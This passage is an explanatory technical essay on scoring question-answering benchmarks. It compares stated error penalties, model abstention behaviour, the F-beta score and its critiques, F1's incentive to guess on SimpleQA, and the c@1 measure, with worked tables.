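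Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues point out that the metric does not measure hallucination, since a model that is always wrong but always states 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

The survey covers only a few headline leaderboards, most of which the researchers consulted in June 2025. HELM's wider collection includes questions to which "I don't know" is the right answer, and the Intelligence Index now gives some weight to the hallucination rate.

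Kalai and colleagues propose adding an error penalty to existing benchmarks and stating it in each question, an approach they call an "open rubric". If the penalty is hidden, a model can lose points by assuming the wrong penalty, even if its estimate of its chance of being right is exact. Stating the penalty removes that ambiguity. When the penalty is zero, the prompt includes an instruction to make a best guess.

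They tested the proposal on four frontier models in February 2026, using the full SimpleQA set, to see whether each scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers twice and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below shows the mean score without the method and then with it.

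| Model | L = 0, unstated | L = 1, unstated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowers every model's score under ordinary scoring (first column), so a developer who cared about that score would reject the method. With a stated rule, the method raises every score at both penalties, and it also did so at penalties of 3 and 9.

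The results support penalizing errors more clearly than they support stating the penalty in the prompt. At a penalty of 1, the method helps all four models whether or not the prompt mentions the penalty. The case for an open rubric therefore rests partly on the small gains at L = 0, where the researchers used a different method. The prompt there told the models never to abstain, so each model picked the better of its two answers.

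Stating the penalty does change the scores, however. Without the method, it raises GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. It also reverses the order of the models behind Gemini 3 Pro, which is Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 when the penalty is unstated. The researchers caution that they did not design the experiment to compare models, but it suggests that scores under an unstated penalty partly measure how cautious a model is by default.

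All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the method, so always abstaining would have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

A stated penalty is useful only if models act on it. In November 2026, Moon tested this on 12 versions of small open models with three to eight billion parameters. The test used 1,000 short factual questions and stated the penalty in Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 scored below zero.

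Moon then took 500 of the questions and added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At the 75% threshold, the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. An evaluator who looked only at that rate could miss that the models still weren't following the rule, which requires more abstention at higher thresholds. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered it by 5.5 points.

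Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, unless its confidence has changed. Under the original wording, models broke this pattern in an average of 13.5% of their decisions, and one model did so in 40%. Rewording the rule at a fixed threshold of 75% moved the abstention rate between 10% and 35%, far more than changing the threshold did.

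The models may have had no good estimate of their own accuracy. To check, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt posed the same choice without an actual question. Some models relied partly on their own estimate instead of the stated one, so the test does not completely isolate the failure to follow the threshold, but poor estimates cannot easily explain an average so close to zero.

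These findings may not apply to the strongest models, which did respond to the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. But larger models don't necessarily follow it precisely. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was only 10%.

Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model to answer or abstain at two thresholds, and it answered fewer questions at 30%, a threshold it hadn't been trained on, than at 50%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but at 75% it still did no better than always abstaining. Its abstention was also fragile, since asking it to reply in a few words raised the share of questions it answered at that threshold to 93%.

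Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model. A separate program estimates the probability that an answer is right and shows the answer only if that probability exceeds t. Raising t therefore never makes the system answer more often, but the results depend on how good the estimates are. Moon's version beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 50% when he calibrated it on the test questions. When he calibrated it on one set of questions and applied it to a harder set, its score fell below zero at a threshold of 75%.

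Terven and colleagues found a similar result with Qwen3-14B. They trained a selector to judge the model's answers and compared it with a filter based on the model's own confidence. On TriviaQA, the model answered 30.9% of questions with the selector and got 14.5% of those wrong, compared with 20.2% answered and 23.0% of those wrong with the filter. On NQ-Open, the selector still scored higher than the filter, but lower than abstaining on every question would have.

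### Choosing a penalty

No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. Ravikumar makes the same point about creative writing, medical questions and legal advice. The Omniscience Index sets the penalty at 1 to match the reward for a correct answer, which is a natural choice but doesn't measure how much harm errors do.

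The usual reply is to publish scores for a range of penalties and let readers use the one that fits their situation. This gives up the single ranking that made a composite score attractive, but readers often need only a rough idea of how much an error matters to them. In the worked example, B is the best choice for any penalty between one third of a point and four points. A leaderboard that needs one headline figure can fix a penalty in advance and publish the scores for other penalties beside it.

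Re-scoring also treats each model's behavior as fixed. Model A never abstained, perhaps because its prompt didn't include a penalty for errors. A low score at L = 3 shows that its existing answers would serve a cautious user badly, but it might abstain on some questions if the prompt stated the penalty. Testing this requires a new run, and the result will depend on both the model's knowledge and how well it follows instructions.

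The other main objection is that real users rarely state a penalty. Kalai and colleagues agree that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. They add that such tests could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, if evaluators could agree on the harms. They defend stated penalties by arguing that people also adjust to known stakes, as students do when they guess more on an exam than in everyday life. A company that deploys a model could also write a threshold into the model's standing instructions so that users would not have to. That would work only with models that adjust to the threshold, and Moon's small models did not.

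The AA-Omniscience prompt is a compromise between the two approaches. It tells the model that abstaining is better than being wrong, which is closer to what a user might say, but it doesn't specify how much better. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% confident will decline many questions that it had a better than even chance of getting right, and answering each of them would have raised its expected score.

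## What the F-beta score measures

An error penalty subtracts the same number of points for every wrong answer, whereas with the F-beta score, the number of false results that one more correct result can offset depends on how well the system already does. Evaluators use the score for search engines, medical classifiers and automated code reviewers. METEOR, a score for machine translation, contains a version of it. Evaluators can also calculate an F-beta score for question answering, with attempted accuracy as precision and success rate as recall.

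### Two forms of the formula

Suppose a collection holds 100 documents relevant to a query. A search engine returns 80 documents, of which 60 are relevant. Those 60 are true positives (TP), the other 20 are false positives (FP), and the 40 relevant documents the engine missed are false negatives (FN). The irrelevant documents it left out are true negatives.

Precision: P = TP/(TP + FP) = 60/80 = 0.75

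Recall: R = TP/(TP + FN) = 60/100 = 0.60

The F-beta score is the weighted harmonic mean of the two:

1/F = [1/(1 + β²)] × (1/P) + [β²/(1 + β²)] × (1/R)

In counts, the same score is

F = (1 + β²)TP ÷ [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

With β = 1, the common F1 score, the engine scores 120/180, or 0.667. With β = 2 it scores 0.625, closer to its recall, and with β = 0.5 it scores 0.714, closer to its precision. At β = 0 the score equals precision, and as β grows it approaches recall. The two forms differ only when the system finds nothing relevant. The harmonic form then divides by zero, while the count form gives 0 as long as there was something to find or the system returned something.

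The lower of precision and recall has more effect on F1, because a harmonic mean averages reciprocals and the reciprocal of a small number is large. F1 can never exceed twice the lower value. A search engine that returns all of 10,000 documents when only 100 are relevant has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. The arithmetic mean of those is 0.505, but F1 is about 0.02.

A system that returns every item gets a low F1 score only when relevant items are rare. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) points out that such a system gets an F1 of 1/3 when 20% of the items are relevant, and 2/3 when half are.

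### Origin

Christen and colleagues trace the score to C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook on information retrieval, the study of search systems. He wanted one number for users who care about both precision and recall. He assumed that a user might give up one point of precision to gain one point of recall, but would not make the same trade again. On a plot of precision against recall, the lines joining equally good systems must then curve toward the origin. Both the harmonic mean and the geometric mean produce such lines, so Christen and colleagues call the choice of the harmonic mean arbitrary.

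Van Rijsbergen's own measure was E, which equals 1 − F, so lower values were better. The letter F dates from a 1992 conference on extracting information from text. According to an account that Christen and colleagues quote, the organizers accidentally took the letter from a different function in his book.

### What beta sets

Van Rijsbergen described beta as the number of times more importance a user gives to recall than to precision. But the weight on recall in the formula is β²/(1 + β²), which is 0.8 when β = 2, or four times the weight on precision. The trade-off rate, here the precision lost per unit of recall gained, reconciles the two descriptions. It is

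(∂F/∂R) ÷ (∂F/∂P) = (βP/R)²

Small changes in precision (P) and recall (R) have equal effects on the F-beta score when R = βP. With β = 2, a small gain in recall raises the score four times as much as the same gain in precision when precision and recall are equal, and by the same amount when recall is twice precision.

For the search engine above, the rate under F1 is 1.56. An engine with the precision and recall values swapped would have the same F1 but a rate of 0.64. When the number of relevant items is fixed, one more true positive offsets (1 + β²)/F − 1 extra false positives. Under F1, that is two for this engine and nine for an engine with an F1 of 0.2.

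The choice of beta can reorder a leaderboard. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, score AI tools that comment on proposed code changes. Precision is the share of a tool's suggestions that developers acted on, and recall is the share of the issues developers fixed that the tool had raised. Most of the researchers work for the company that maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks. These are four of the 11 tools in their test of different betas, with ranks in brackets:

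| Tool | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0.761 | 0.469 | 0.674 (1) | 0.580 (1) | 0.507 (2) |
| CodeRabbit | 0.554 | 0.499 | 0.542 (8) | 0.525 (2) | 0.510 (1) |
| Greptile | 0.728 | 0.374 | 0.613 (2) | 0.494 (6) | 0.414 (7) |
| Qodo | 0.565 | 0.389 | 0.517 (11) | 0.461 (7) | 0.421 (6) |

CodeRabbit rises from eighth place to first as beta goes from 0.5 to 2. It overtakes Cubic only when beta exceeds about 1.96, just below the value of 2 used in F2. The rank correlation between F1 and F2 is 0.955, but between F0.5 and F2 it is only 0.273. Under F1, an extra point of recall offsets a loss of 3.8 points of precision for Greptile and 1.2 points for CodeRabbit.

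Zhang and colleagues also ran 11 tools on a separate test, in which experts had listed the real issues in 50 code changes. Precision ranked the tools similarly in both tests, with a correlation of 0.69, and recall did so to some extent (0.53). But the two F1 rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The researchers' explanation is that a missed issue means something different in each test. That can't be the whole explanation, because recall alone agreed better than F1 did. Another probable factor is that F1 is pulled toward the lower of precision and recall. Precision was higher for every tool in the developer data, so F1 mostly followed recall there. In the expert test recall was usually higher, so F1 mostly followed precision. With only 11 tools, all these correlations are rough.

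### True negatives

The F-beta formula does not include true negatives. Christen and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three classifiers, each tested on 300 positive and 700 negative items. All three have an F1 of 0.769.

| Classifier | TP | FP | FN | True negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 250 | 100 | 50 | 600 | 0.714 | 0.833 |
| Second | 195 | 12 | 105 | 688 | 0.942 | 0.650 |
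| Third | 280 | 148 | 20 | 552 | 0.654 | 0.933 |

If the positives are cancer patients, the second classifier raises 12 false alarms and misses 105 patients, while the third raises 148 and misses 20. Christen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report precision and recall whenever they report F1, and to use F1 only when the negative class doesn't matter.

Powers (2015) objects more strongly in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*. His main example comes from programs that label words by part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time, and some systems raised their F-scores by always calling it a noun. That rule has a recall of 100%, a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.947 when nouns are the positive class, but an F1 of 0 when verbs are. Powers prefers informedness, which is recall plus the share of negatives correctly rejected, minus 1. The rule's informedness is 0 whichever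 class counts as positive.

The standard defense of leaving true negatives out of the F-beta score is that search has no meaningful count of them. A collection can contain any number of irrelevant documents, and adding a million more that the engine correctly ignores should not improve its score. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, describe a similar problem in matching records across two databases. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of true matches, so a program that labels every pair a non-match can easily be 99.99% accurate.

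Powers accepts that the F-score is reasonable when only one class is of interest. That supports using the score for search and record matching, but not for tasks such as medical screening, where a correct negative result matters to the patient.

### Weights that change with the system

Hand and Christen raise a different objection, which applies even to search. They rewrite F1 as a weighted arithmetic mean:

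F1 = pR + (1 − p)P, where p = P/(P + R)

The weight on recall, p, is 0.46 for the first classifier in the table above, 0.59 for the second and 0.41 for the third. Hand and Christen argue that the importance of recall should depend on the problem and the user, not on the method being tested. As one remedy, they suggest adjusting every method to label the same number of items positive, which makes p the same for all of them. If that number equals the number of items that are actually positive, precision, recall and F1 are equal.

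The objection is strongest for a user who wants to trade precision for recall at a constant rate. Van Rijsbergen assumed a user whose rate changes, and any score that reflects such preferences will have shifting weights when written as an arithmetic mean. But he had no evidence that real users' rates change in the way the harmonic mean implies. Hand and Christen note that even doctors find it hard to state a single ratio between the two kinds of error.

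In the rewritten formula, p changes whenever precision or recall does, so the trade-off rate between them is the square of p/(1 − p), or 2.10 for the second classifier. Christen and colleagues read p/(1 − p) itself, which is 1.45, as the relative importance of recall, but that reading treats p as fixed.

Christen and colleagues recommend the arithmetic mean of precision and recall for users with no particular weights in mind. With this mean, a gain in precision always counts as much as an equal gain in recall, but the engine that returned all 10,000 documents scores above 0.5.

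### Averaging over tasks

Evaluators often need one F-score for several tasks. They can compute it in at least three ways, and the results can differ widely. They can average the tasks' F-scores, pool the counts and compute one F-score from the totals, or average precision and recall separately and combine the averages, as Zhang and colleagues do across code changes.

Suppose one task has 100 relevant items and another has 10. System X returns 60 items on the large task, all relevant, and 50 on the small one, including all 10 relevant items. System Y returns 50 relevant items and 30 false positives on the large task, and 8 relevant items and 2 false positives on the small one.

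| System | F1, large task | F1, small task | Mean of F1 scores | F1 of pooled counts | F1 of mean precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.750 | 0.333 | 0.542 | 0.636 | 0.686 |
| Y | 0.556 | 0.800 | 0.678 | 0.580 | 0.680 |

Y has the higher mean F1 score, but X scores higher on the pooled counts, which the large task dominates. The two are almost level in the last column because X's perfect precision on one task offsets its poor precision on the other.

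*Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* reports an informal survey of dozens of papers that used cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a system on part of the data and test it on the rest. The papers computed F-scores in different ways, and most didn't specify how.

Powers argues that averaging F-scores is meaningless. Recall divides the true positives by the number of real positives, and precision divides them by the number of predicted positives. F1 divides them by the average of those two counts, which doesn't correspond to any actual set of items.

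Christen and colleagues describe a rescaled version of F1 that supports his point. Their score, F*, equals F1/(2 − F1), or TP/(TP + FP + FN), which is the share of true positives among all items that are positive or labeled positive. On any single task, F* ranks systems exactly as F1 does, but averaging over tasks can change the order. A system with F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.3 on two tasks averages 0.60, behind a system that scores 0.62 on both. Their F* averages are 0.50 and 0.45, which puts the first system ahead. A ranking by average F1 therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

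### Ranking axioms

These criticisms mostly concern the values of the F-score. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, examine the rankings it produces. They use three axioms for a sensible ranking:

- Adding or removing a method must not change the order of the others.
- A method that is certain to give results no better than another's must not rank above it.
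- A program that picks among several methods at random, without looking at the item, must not rank above the best of them or below the worst.

F-beta satisfies all three for every beta, but the arithmetic and geometric means of precision and recall do not. The 10,000-document collection shows how the two means fail. One engine returns every document, which gives it a precision of 0.01 and a recall of 1. A second returns a single relevant document, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.01. A program that tosses a coin for each document to decide which engine to follow would return, on average, 50.5 relevant documents and 4,950 irrelevant ones.

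| Score | Either engine alone | Coin-toss mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.505 | 0.258 |
| Geometric mean | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| F1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The mixture ranks below both engines on the first two scores, which breaks the third axiom and counts against the arithmetic mean that Christen and colleagues recommend. *The Tile* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) advises averaging the importance that two scores give to each kind of outcome instead of the scores themselves. Averaging precision and recall equally in this way gives F1.

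Satisfying the axioms is a weak requirement, though. *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, notes that even a ranking in which every method ties satisfies them.

### From the precision ranking to the recall ranking

A method that beats another on both precision and recall also beats it on F-beta, whatever the beta. Beta matters only for contested pairs, which precision and recall put in opposite orders. As beta rises from zero, each contested pair swaps once, at

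β² = −(1/P₁ − 1/P₂) ÷ (1/R₁ − 1/R₂)

where the subscripts mark the two methods. The rankings therefore form a shortest path from the precision ranking to the recall ranking, with no unnecessary swaps. Weighted arithmetic and geometric means have this property too, so it is the axioms that favor F-beta. Piérard and colleagues define the best compromise as the midpoint of the path, where half of the contested pairs have swapped. The balanced β² is the median of the swap values.

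F1 can be far from that midpoint. On a fixed set of items, F-beta ranks methods by TP ÷ (FP + β² × number of positives). If positives are so rare that false positives far outnumber them, the β² term has little effect and the ranking is nearly the same as ranking by precision. Rare positives alone don't guarantee this, because methods that also make few false positives can still differ in both precision and recall. When positives are very common, the β² term dominates and the ranking is nearly the same as ranking by recall.

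Piérard and colleagues' main example is a medical leaderboard for programs that classify aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels of the brain, as ruptured or unruptured. Varying beta produces 44 different rankings of the 16 entries with distinct results. The balanced beta is 0.426. The organizers ranked by F2 because they considered finding dangerous aneurysms more important than avoiding false alarms. But every beta of 1.508 or more, including the 2 used in F2, ranks the entries exactly as recall alone does, so precision had no effect on the order.

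The next table gives results for several theoretical distributions of classifiers and one real collection. Kendall's tau measures how closely the precision and recall rankings agree. The last column gives the share of contested pairs that F1 puts in the same order as the midpoint ranking. The bottom of that scale is 50%, the share that precision or recall alone would get.

| Classifiers compared | Kendall's tau | F1's agreement with the midpoint |
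|---|---|---|
| All possible results, equally likely | 0.33 | 100% |
| Fixed share of true negatives | 0.33 | 100% |
| Fixed share of positives | 0.50 | 50–100%, highest at 38% positives |
| Fixed share of positives, no worse than chance | 0 | 50–100%, highest at 32.5% positives |
| Fixed share of positives, close to perfect | 0 to 0.50 | 88–100%, rising to 100% as nearly all items become positive |
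| About 60 methods on each of 53 videos | −0.31 to 0.65 | 52–100%, mean 78% |

The videos come from a public test of programs that separate moving objects from the background. The balanced beta ranged from 0.29 to 22.79 and fell between 0.5 and 2 for only 35 of the 53 videos. Setting β² to the ratio of average false positives to average false negatives raised the mean agreement to 90%.

The difference is smaller in practice, because precision and recall ranked 62% of pairs the same way on average. F1 therefore differed from the midpoint ranking on roughly 8% of all pairs.

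### Whether the midpoint is what a user wants

The balanced beta depends on which methods are compared. If 10% of items are positive and every possible classifier is equally likely, it is about 2.35. If all the classifiers are close to perfect, it is between 0.8 and 1, although the harm from a missed case or a false alarm has not changed.

Recomputing beta for each set of entries also loses the stability that the first axiom requires. Suppose one classifier has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, and another has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8. If the only other entry has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.45, the balanced β² is 0.63 and the first classifier ranks above the second. If that entry instead has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.95, the balanced β² rises to 0.94 and the order reverses. Fixing beta in advance avoids this, but the fixed value may not be the midpoint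 for the actual entries.

On the aneurysm leaderboard, the balanced beta of 0.426 gives recall only 15% of the weight, though the organizers wanted recall to count more than precision. Piérard and colleagues allow for such preferences by replacing the median with another percentile. To favor recall four to one in the ranking, they take the 80th percentile of the swap values, which gives a beta of 0.914. Recall still gets only 46% of the weight in the formula. It is hard to see how a doctor would choose a percentile, since it marks a position along a path of rankings rather than an amount of harm.

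The path is more useful as a check. If the organizers had reported how closely the F2 ranking matched the precision and recall rankings, they would have seen that F2 was ranking by recall alone. That may still have been the right order for these entries if missed aneurysms do enough harm. But F2 doesn't weigh missed ruptures against false alarms in a fixed ratio. In the official results, one more correctly identified rupture would have offset about 6 extra false alarms for the winning team, which scored 0.702, and about 12 for the third-placed team, which scored 0.377. Organizers who can say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed rupture could instead deduct points for each error in that ratio.

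## F-scores applied to models that may decline to answer

Van Rijsbergen's measure assumed a collection of relevant and irrelevant documents. A question-answering benchmark usually has no irrelevant items, because every question has an answer the model should find. Wei and colleagues nevertheless used an F-score for SimpleQA, with success rate in place of recall and attempted accuracy in place of precision. They describe the two rates as similar, but not identical, to recall and precision.

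### SimpleQA's formula

Suppose a model attempts M of N items and gets C of them right. Its attempted accuracy is C/M and its success rate is C/N, so the harmonic mean is

F1 = 2 ÷ (M/C + N/C) = 2C/(N + M)

M is the number of correct and wrong answers, and N also includes the items the model left unanswered. The formula can therefore be written as

F1 = 2C ÷ (2C + 2 × wrong + unanswered)

A wrong answer adds twice as much to the denominator as an abstention because it counts as both a false positive (the model returned something incorrect) and a false negative (it missed the right answer). An abstention counts only as a false negative.

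For other values of beta, the score is (1 + β²)C ÷ (β²N + M). A wrong answer adds (1 + β²)/β² times as much to the denominator as an abstention does, which is 5 times as much when β = 0.5 and 1.25 times as much when β = 2.

Models that behave very differently can have the same F1. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that attempts every question and gets 30% right, for an F1 of 30%. A model with an attempted accuracy of 80% has the same F1 with a success rate of about 19%. The first model answers 70% of the questions wrong, and the second about 5%.

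### When a guess raises the score

Suppose a model is about to abstain on a question, but has a best guess with a probability p of being right. If it answers, M rises by 1 whether or not the guess is right, and C rises by p on average. Its expected score becomes 2(C + p)/(N + M + 1). This is higher than the old score of 2C/(N + M) when

(C + p)(N + M) > C(N + M + 1)

Subtracting C(N + M) from both sides leaves p(N + M) > C, or

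p > C/(N + M) = F1/2

The same steps for any beta give p > F-beta/(1 + β²).

A model with an F1 of 30% therefore gains, on average, from any guess that is more than 15% likely to be right. Since F1 cannot exceed 100%, this threshold cannot exceed 50%. With a fixed error penalty, the evaluator chooses one threshold for every model, whereas under F1 each model's threshold and effective error penalty depend on its own score. The last column below gives L = F1/(2 − F1), the error penalty that would produce the same threshold.

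| F1 | Confidence threshold | Equivalent error penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.18 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.43 |
| 90% | 45% | 0.82 |

A wrong answer lowers F1 least for the weakest models, which are the most likely to give one. In an extreme case, a model has a 5% chance of being right on every question and cannot tell which of its answers are right. If it answers half the questions, its F1 is about 3.3%. If it answers them all, its F1 rises to 5%, even though 95% of its answers are wrong.

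A lower beta raises the confidence threshold for answering, but the threshold still depends on the model's score. With β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.8 times the score, so it reaches 75% only when the score is about 94%. No single beta can therefore set a 75% threshold for every model.

A model can't apply the rule by itself because it has no access to its own F1 during the test. A developer can measure the score and then adjust how readily the model answers. The adjustment has to be repeated because each round of worthwhile guesses raises the score, which raises the threshold. The threshold settles at half of the best F1 the model can reach.

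### Earlier statements of the problem

Wei and colleagues recognize that F1 encourages guessing, and credit the point to Adam Kalai, later the first author of the proposal to state error penalties in the prompt. But they describe a weaker form of this incentive. In the main text, they say that a model whose performance is below 50% should always guess when it is at least 50% sure. In the appendix, they drop the condition about performance and prove that a guess with a better than even chance of being correct raises the expected score whatever the model's other results.

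That is true, but 50% is only the highest the threshold can be. The highest F-score in the paper's results was 44.8%, for o1-preview, which would have gained from guesses that were just over 22% likely to be right. Claude 3 Haiku, with 8.2%, would have gained from guesses at just over 4%. The paper's account also doesn't distinguish F1 from a fixed penalty of one point per error, which makes guessing worthwhile at the same 50%. The paper then suggests a fixed penalty as a metric without the loophole, for anyone willing to set a "somewhat arbitrary" value for it.

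The stronger result was already known for classifiers. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, studied programs that estimate the probability that an item is positive and then label it. If the probabilities are accurate, a program maximizes F1 by labeling an item positive when its probability is at least half of the best achievable F1. The number of actual positives corresponds to N in SimpleQA, and the number of items labeled positive corresponds to M.

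Lipton and colleagues contrast this with decisions where each kind of error has a fixed penalty and the threshold depends only on those penalties. Under F1, the right label for one item depends on the other items in the batch. An item with a 0.1 probability of being positive should get a positive label if it is the most likely positive in the batch. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same item should get a negative label.

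Whether a model should answer a benchmark question also depends on its F1 on the whole test. A model that is 20% sure of an answer should give it on a test where its F1 is 30%, but withhold it on an easier test where its F1 is 60%, even though the question and the harm from a wrong answer are the same. Adding easy questions to a benchmark therefore raises the confidence a model needs to answer the hard ones.

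Lipton and colleagues also prove that a classifier with no useful information maximizes its expected F1 by labeling everything positive. They were concerned with a system that tags medical articles with any of 26,853 subject labels. If the system lost the information it needed to recognize a rare label, maximizing the average F1 across labels could lead it to apply that label frequently, which they call far from desirable.

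### The three models under F-scores

The next table gives the F-scores of models A, B and C from the worked example. Format failures count as unanswered here, so the models attempted 980, 500 and 700 of the 1,000 items.

| Model | F0.5 | F1 | F2 | Guessing threshold under F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.8 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 25.3% |
| B | 66.7 | 53.3 | 44.4 | 26.7% |
| C | 59.2 | 52.9 | 47.9 | 26.5% |

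B scores highest under F0.5 and F1, and A scores highest under F2. C scores highest when beta is between about 1.05 and 1.35, a range that includes the point where A and B tie (about 1.19). Each of the three models therefore wins for some plausible beta.

B ranks first on F1 because it makes few errors, but it could raise its F1 further by guessing, even if most of the guesses were wrong. If B guessed on the 490 questions where it abstained and got 30% of them right, it would add 147 correct answers and 343 wrong ones. Its F1 would rise from 53.3 to 55.0, while its errors would increase from 100 to 443 and its attempted accuracy would fall from 80% to 55%. With a penalty of one point per error, its total would drop from 300 points to 104.

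### SimpleQA's results under fixed penalties

Ravikumar re-scored the outcomes that Wei and colleagues published, using penalties of one and two points per wrong answer. All eight models are from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the results are useful now only for comparing the scores. Numbers in brackets are ranks.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
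|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 (1) | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 (2) | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 (3) | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 29.3 (4) | −13.4 (3) | −50.3 (4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6 (7) | −81.9 (8) | −172.4 (8) |
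| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 9.4 (5) | −55.3 (7) | −118.7 (7) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 9.2 (6) | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 (8) | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |

The rows are in order of success rate. Ranking them by F-score instead only moves GPT-4o-mini from fifth place to seventh, behind o1-mini and Claude 3 Sonnet. A penalty of 1 changes the order much more, and GPT-4o falls from second place to sixth.

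GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65%. With 34 percentage points more attempts, GPT-4o had 9.3 points more correct answers, a rate of about 27% on the extra attempts. That rate is well above half of either model's F-score, so the extra answers put GPT-4o ahead on F1. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, extra answers raise the score only if more than 50% of them are correct, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet is ahead. The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.38.

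GPT-4o's drop in the ranking does not show that the models above it were more useful. Claude 3 Haiku, which ranked one place higher at a penalty of 1, was wrong almost four times as often as it was right. Ravikumar adds that the models in third to fifth place at this penalty are only 1.1 points apart and should count as tied. At a penalty of 2, the models that left three quarters of the questions unanswered rank first and second.

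When the threshold is higher than any model's attempted accuracy, as in both of Ravikumar's columns, the ranking depends heavily on how rarely each model answers. The F-score avoids this because a model that never answers correctly scores zero. A lower fixed penalty also avoids it. At a penalty of 0.25, the first four models are in the same order as on the F-score, and all four score well above zero. With a fixed penalty, the evaluator also knows how much each error counts, and that amount is the same for every model.

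### Credit at the system's own success rate

c@1, an older measure from question answering, also ties the value of an abstention to the system's own results, but does so deliberately. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, started from the rule that deducts one point for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to giving half a point for each unanswered question. They objected that half a point is arbitrary and that every system gets the same credit for an unanswered question, however well it does on the questions it answers.

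Their alternative values each unanswered question at the system's success rate. With U unanswered questions, the score is

c@1 = (C/N) × (1 + U/N)

The score equals the ordinary success rate when a system answers everything, and zero when it answers nothing. Peñas and Rodrigo considered using attempted accuracy as the credit for each unanswered question, but the whole score then reduces to attempted accuracy, so a system could get a perfect score by answering one question correctly and leaving the rest blank.

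c@1 was tested on 44 sets of results from a 2009 competition with 500 questions. Two Romanian-language systems had almost the same number of correct answers, 237 and 236. The first gave 156 wrong answers and left 107 questions blank, while the second answered everything and got 264 wrong. Both had a success rate of 0.47, but c@1 was 0.58 for the first and 0.47 for the second. In a German pair, the system that left more questions blank had two fewer correct answers but a higher c@1, 0.44 to 0.38. F1 would have ranked both pairs in the same order as c@1.

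Peñas and Rodrigo also compared results on random halves of the questions to see how often each measure could separate two systems with 95% confidence. They could separate the systems in 58.4% of comparisons with c@1, 59.3% with the one-point penalty and 55.0% with the success rate. So c@1 loses little statistical power, but these figures don't show whether it gives abstentions the right credit.

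The guessing threshold for c@1 can be derived in the same way as for F1. On a large test it is approximately C/(N + U), compared with C/(N + M) for F1. For a system that answers everything, the c@1 threshold equals the system's success rate, which is twice the F1 threshold. A strong system can therefore have a threshold above 50% under c@1, which is impossible under F1.

In the worked example, c@1 is 0.600 for B, 0.585 for C and 0.510 for A. The confidence needed to justify a guess is about 27% for B, 35% for C and 49% for A. A guesses most and has the highest threshold, which is sensible if the aim is to discourage both excessive guessing and excessive abstention. But c@1 still penalizes a weak system's errors only lightly. A system that answers everything and gets 10% right needs only 10% confidence to justify a guess.

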